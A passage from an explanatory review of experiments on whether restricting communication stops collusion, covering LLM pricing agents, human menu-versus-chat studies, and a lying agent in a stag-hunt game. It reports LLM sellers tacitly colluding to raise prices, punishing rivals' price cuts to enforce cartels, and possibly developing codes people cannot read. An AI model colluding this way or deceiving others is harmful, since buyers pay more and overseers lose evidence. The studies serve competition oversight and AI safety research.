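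The collapse in the informed ring also depended on which models were in the group. Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so only 7% and 8% of the time. Every group contained one agent of each model, so either Mixtral or DeepSeek alone was enough to make almost every hunt fail.

Finally, the researchers put the liar into the informed star. Honest agents hunted stag 13% of the time when the liar was in the centre and 28% when it was elsewhere, compared with 24% when there was no liar. A liar outside the centre did no visible further harm, because most agents were already hunting hare. This caution lowered earnings when everyone was honest, as agents in the informed star earned 2.3 points per round, compared with 7.6 in informed groups that could see every word. With a liar present, the caution helped. Honest agents in the star earned 2.2 to 2.6 points,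 while those who could see every word, including the liar's, earned 1.5.

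## Does limiting the channel prevent collusion in markets?

In most of the games described so far, cooperation benefits everyone in the game and harms nobody outside it. But when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, which economists call collusion, their customers pay more. Collusion is explicit if the sellers agree on the high price, and tacit if they never discuss it.

Competition law mostly targets agreements to collude. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, point out that American and European bans on price fixing are effectively bans on certain conversations, and that authorities look for evidence of them. They quote a document from a European case against wood pulp producers in which the Finnish producers' sales organization promises to respect a Spanish rival's dominance in Spain if the rival raises its prices elsewhere, and threatens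 to reconsider if it learns of prices below $360. Restricting the channel could prevent deals like this, or it could remove the evidence while prices stay just as high.

### What sellers gain and buyers lose

Many studies of pricing algorithms use the same game. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and buyers gradually switch to the cheaper product, or buy nothing, as prices rise. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives the two benchmark prices. At the competitive price of 1.473, neither firm gains by changing its own price. The monopoly price of 1.925 gives the two firms the highest combined profit. The game's demand formula then yields the other figures:

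| | Both charge 1.473 | Both charge 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold by the two firms | 94 | 73 |
| Profit per firm | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| Buyers' benefit beyond what they pay | 71.5 | 32.7 |

When the firms collude, they together gain about 23 and the buyers lose about 39. The difference is lost because some buyers no longer buy the product, even though they would have paid more than it costs to make.

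Each firm is also tempted to cheat on the other. Cooper and Kühn's experiment uses a simpler game that makes this temptation easy to see:

| Your profit | The other's price is low | The other's price is medium | The other's price is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your price is low | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| Your price is medium | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| Your price is high | −24 | −24 | 60 |

Two sellers earn 60 each if both charge the high price, and 15 each if competition drives both to the low price. If one charges the medium price while the other charges the high price, the first earns 114 and the second loses 24. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price.

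Repetition makes collusion possible without any talk. Suppose both sellers play the trigger strategy, with the low price as the punishment. If $\delta$ is the chance of another round, undercutting doesn't pay when

$$\frac{60}{1-\delta} \ge 114 + \frac{15\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \frac{54}{99} \approx 0.55.$$

Collusion only works if each seller expects the other to punish a price cut. Without a channel, sellers have to infer that from past prices or their own reasoning.

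### LLM sellers without a channel

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents play the standard pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. It could write notes to itself but couldn't send messages to its rival. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the rival was also a computer program.

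The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profits, and the other noted that pricing below the competitor typically means selling more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

Expected retaliation explains part of this. Fish and colleagues reset their runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, although no rival had threatened it or could have done so.

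Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't eliminate the problem. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the significant difference between the prompts. Adding a random entrant had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant. The agents had no channel, so these remedies are possible ways to reduce high prices when there are no messages to restrict.

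High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding, because agents can also set prices badly. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran eight markets with pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, using the design of Fish and colleagues. One pair settled on a price so far above the monopoly price that it earned 39% less than it would have by competing.

Tran and Yu tested whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. When the rival was GPT-5.2, it matched the cut in full. A rival interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it, since some reduction is worthwhile even in the short term. When the prompt said that only the current period counted, GPT-5.2 matched 45% of the cut, close to the 40% expected in those markets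 from a seller interested only in current profit. The full match without that prompt therefore seems to depend on concern for future profits.

Even so, only two of the eight GPT-5.2 markets reached cartel-like prices, and the average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2. The conflict is hard to resolve with only eight markets, especially since prices were still falling in two of them when the runs ended after 100 periods.

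Tran and Yu also trained small Qwen agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards an agent for profitable actions. One agent learned against a program that copied its last price, and another against a program that repeatedly undercut it. The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The main examples looked almost identical from outside:

| Trained against | Price | Profit, compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut |
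|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies its price | About twice the cost | 1.50 times | None |
| A rival that undercuts | About twice the cost | 1.49 times | Matches it in full |

Only the second pair had a working cartel. Any seller that undercut the first pair would have ended its high prices, since nobody would have responded to the cut. The result wasn't very robust, because agents trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. But an authority that looked at prices, profits and messages would have found no difference between the two pairs.

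### A menu or a chat between people

Cooper and Kühn tested how much the channel matters when people try to collude. Students played the three-price game above, then a second period with the same partner. There, the two sellers earned 30 each if both chose low, 90 if both chose medium and 120 if both chose high. All three outcomes were stable, so a player could punish cheating in the first period by choosing low or medium in the second. The choices were labelled with letters, and the instructions did not mention prices.

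Whether a punishment deters cheating depends on how harsh it is. Two players who stay high in both periods earn 180 each. Here is what a player earns by undercutting in the first period instead:

| Outcome in the second period | Total for the player who undercut |
|---|---|
| Both choose high, with no punishment | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Both choose medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Both choose low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

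Only the threat of "low" makes it worthwhile to keep the agreement. With a threat of "medium", a player who cheats still ends up 24 points better off.

The students played this game 20 times, each time with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. The experimenters then gave different groups different communication channels.

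| Channel in rounds 11 to 20 | What players could send | How often they chose the high price in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Almost never |
| Simple menu | Proposed choices for the first period | A brief rise, then almost never |
| Menu with conditions | The same, plus choices for the second period that depended on the first | A larger rise, then a fall to 12% in round 20 |
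| Chat before the first period | Anything | High at first, lower until round 17, then back up to 72% in round 20 |
| Chat before both periods | Anything, including reactions to cheating | High throughout |

The larger menu did let players threaten to choose low. Explicit threats were sent in 24% of pairs using the menu, compared with 18% of pairs using chat. But 90% of the menu threats were to choose medium, which was too weak, while every explicit threat in the chat before the first period was to choose low. Players who received a menu threat cheated on 65% of agreements to choose high, compared with 56% for everyone else, so the threats did not help sustain collusion.

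In the chat before the first period, players cheated 10% of the time when the conversation contained an explicit threat and 35% of the time when it didn't. After Cooper and Kühn adjusted for other things the players had written, receiving such a threat lowered the chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Promises to be trustworthy didn't make their recipients any more honest. Threats had been much less effective in the Shanghai experiment with buyers and sellers, where the threatened response was what a selfish seller would have chosen anyway. A threat is more informative in Cooper and Kühn's game because it specifies which of three stable outcomes will follow a betrayal.

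Threats were rare in the first two rounds, so they can't explain why collusion rose as soon as players could chat. They became more common later, which fits the recovery after round 17. Players who chatted also reached an agreement 98% of the time, compared with about half the time for players with a menu, who each sent one message without seeing the other's.

That difference suggested a simple fix for the menu, which Cooper and Kühn (2016) tested at another university in *Communication and Cooperation*. In the new versions, players took turns sending menu messages, either once or twice each. They agreed much more often than before but chose the high price no more often, because their agreements didn't deter cheating. Of the pairs that agreed on a plan for both periods, 96% planned to choose the high price in the second period whatever happened in the first, so cheating in the first period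 would go unpunished.

The few players who used conditional messages did much better. After both players had agreed on the high price, an individual kept to it:

- 44% of the time if neither player's last message made the second period depend on the first;
- 70% of the time if one player's did;
- 93% of the time if both players' did.

These percentages may partly reflect who chose to send such messages, but they suggest that a menu can support collusion when people choose the right messages. Many of the players punished cheats in the second period without having warned them beforehand.

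Chat between the two periods worked for a different reason. Of the players who had been cheated, 73% told their partner off, often harshly, and Cooper and Kühn think that most players kept their agreements partly to avoid this. The financial penalty for cheating was small, and players often forgave it. In theory, the chat should have ruined collusion, because two players who can talk after a betrayal have every reason to forgive and take the 120 points each. Scolding didn't reform the habitual cheats, who cheated about as often afterwards. An LLM seller may not care about being scolded either, so this part of the result may well not carry over.

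### LLM traders with 30-word messages

Simulations from 2023 and 2024 suggested that LLM sellers agree on prices sooner when they can exchange free text, but the models they used are now old. Tran and Yu tested free text in a different market, where two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and then place orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, including some random ones, and uses it to set the price. Large orders push the price towards the true value and reduce the traders' profit on each unit, so colluding traders would both trade less. In this version, their extra profit would come at the market maker's expense.

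The traders in this test were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B agents that were prompted but not trained for the market. With each order, a trader could send a message of up to 30 words, which the other trader saw in the next period. Each setting ran for 40 sessions of 200 periods.

Excluding messages that only reported a value of zero, 79% to 84% of Qwen's messages proposed acting together. More than half suggested trading more, which was the wrong strategy, and only 10% to 24% suggested trading less. A typical message read, "I see V is high. Let's coordinate on buying." If both traders do this, they drive up the price they pay.

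No Qwen message in the judged sample threatened the other trader. When Tran and Yu forced one Qwen trader to switch to its most profitable order, the other didn't respond. Only 16% of Mistral's messages proposed acting together. Some depended on what the rival would do, but these mostly announced the opposite trade or taunted the other trader. None threatened to punish a rival for trading too much.

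Tran and Yu measure how aggressively agents trade by the size of their orders relative to the asset's value. The market's pricing rule makes it possible to convert this measure into profits. If each trader orders $\beta$ units per unit of value, each earns on average

$$\beta\,(1 - 0.471 \times 2\beta).$$

For the Qwen traders, this gives the following estimates:

| | Order per unit of value, each trader | Profit per period, each trader |
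|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Qwen with messages, rival's orders hidden | 1.56 | −0.74 |
| Qwen with messages, rival's orders visible | 1.86 | −1.41 |

The estimates assume that both traders always order the average amount, and uneven orders would make the losses larger. So these agents, which constantly proposed to cooperate, probably lost money, while competing would have earned them a profit. The messages may not have caused the losses, since Qwen traders without messages also ordered far too much in markets with little other trading, because they barely adjusted their orders to the size of the market.

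The result is only weak evidence that free text is harmless. Agents that fail to work out how a cartel makes money can't use a channel to organize one, but a more capable model might work it out.

### Prevention, delay or missing evidence

Removing the channel doesn't reliably prevent collusion between LLM sellers, since GPT-4 agents came close to monopoly profits without one. It may delay collusion if communication speeds up agreement, as it did in older simulations. It also removes evidence, because sellers that never exchange messages leave no written agreement for a court to examine.

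Other evidence of collusion may remain. GPT-5.2's private notes included the instruction to "match the cut immediately next round", which is almost a written cartel rule. But such notes don't reliably predict behaviour, because most of the agents that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments never started one. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market is more informative, but it requires access to the agents and a realistic copy.

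The case for a menu is stronger, but it relies on experiments with people. Among students, collusion largely collapsed within ten rounds, even when the menu contained everything they needed, because they chose threats that were too weak. An LLM seller that can compare 204 with 144 could avoid that mistake. A designer could leave threats off the menu, as in Cooper and Kühn's simple version, but sellers could still demonstrate a punishment through their prices. Limiting sellers to numbers wouldn't solve this problem, since agents might develop a code that people can't easily read.

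None of these experiments tested the same capable LLM sellers in one pricing game under all three conditions (no channel, a menu and free text), then forced price cuts to see whether the other sellers punished them. So we don't know whether a menu would restrain LLM sellers as it restrained students, or whether free text would add much to the collusion that some models achieve without a channel.
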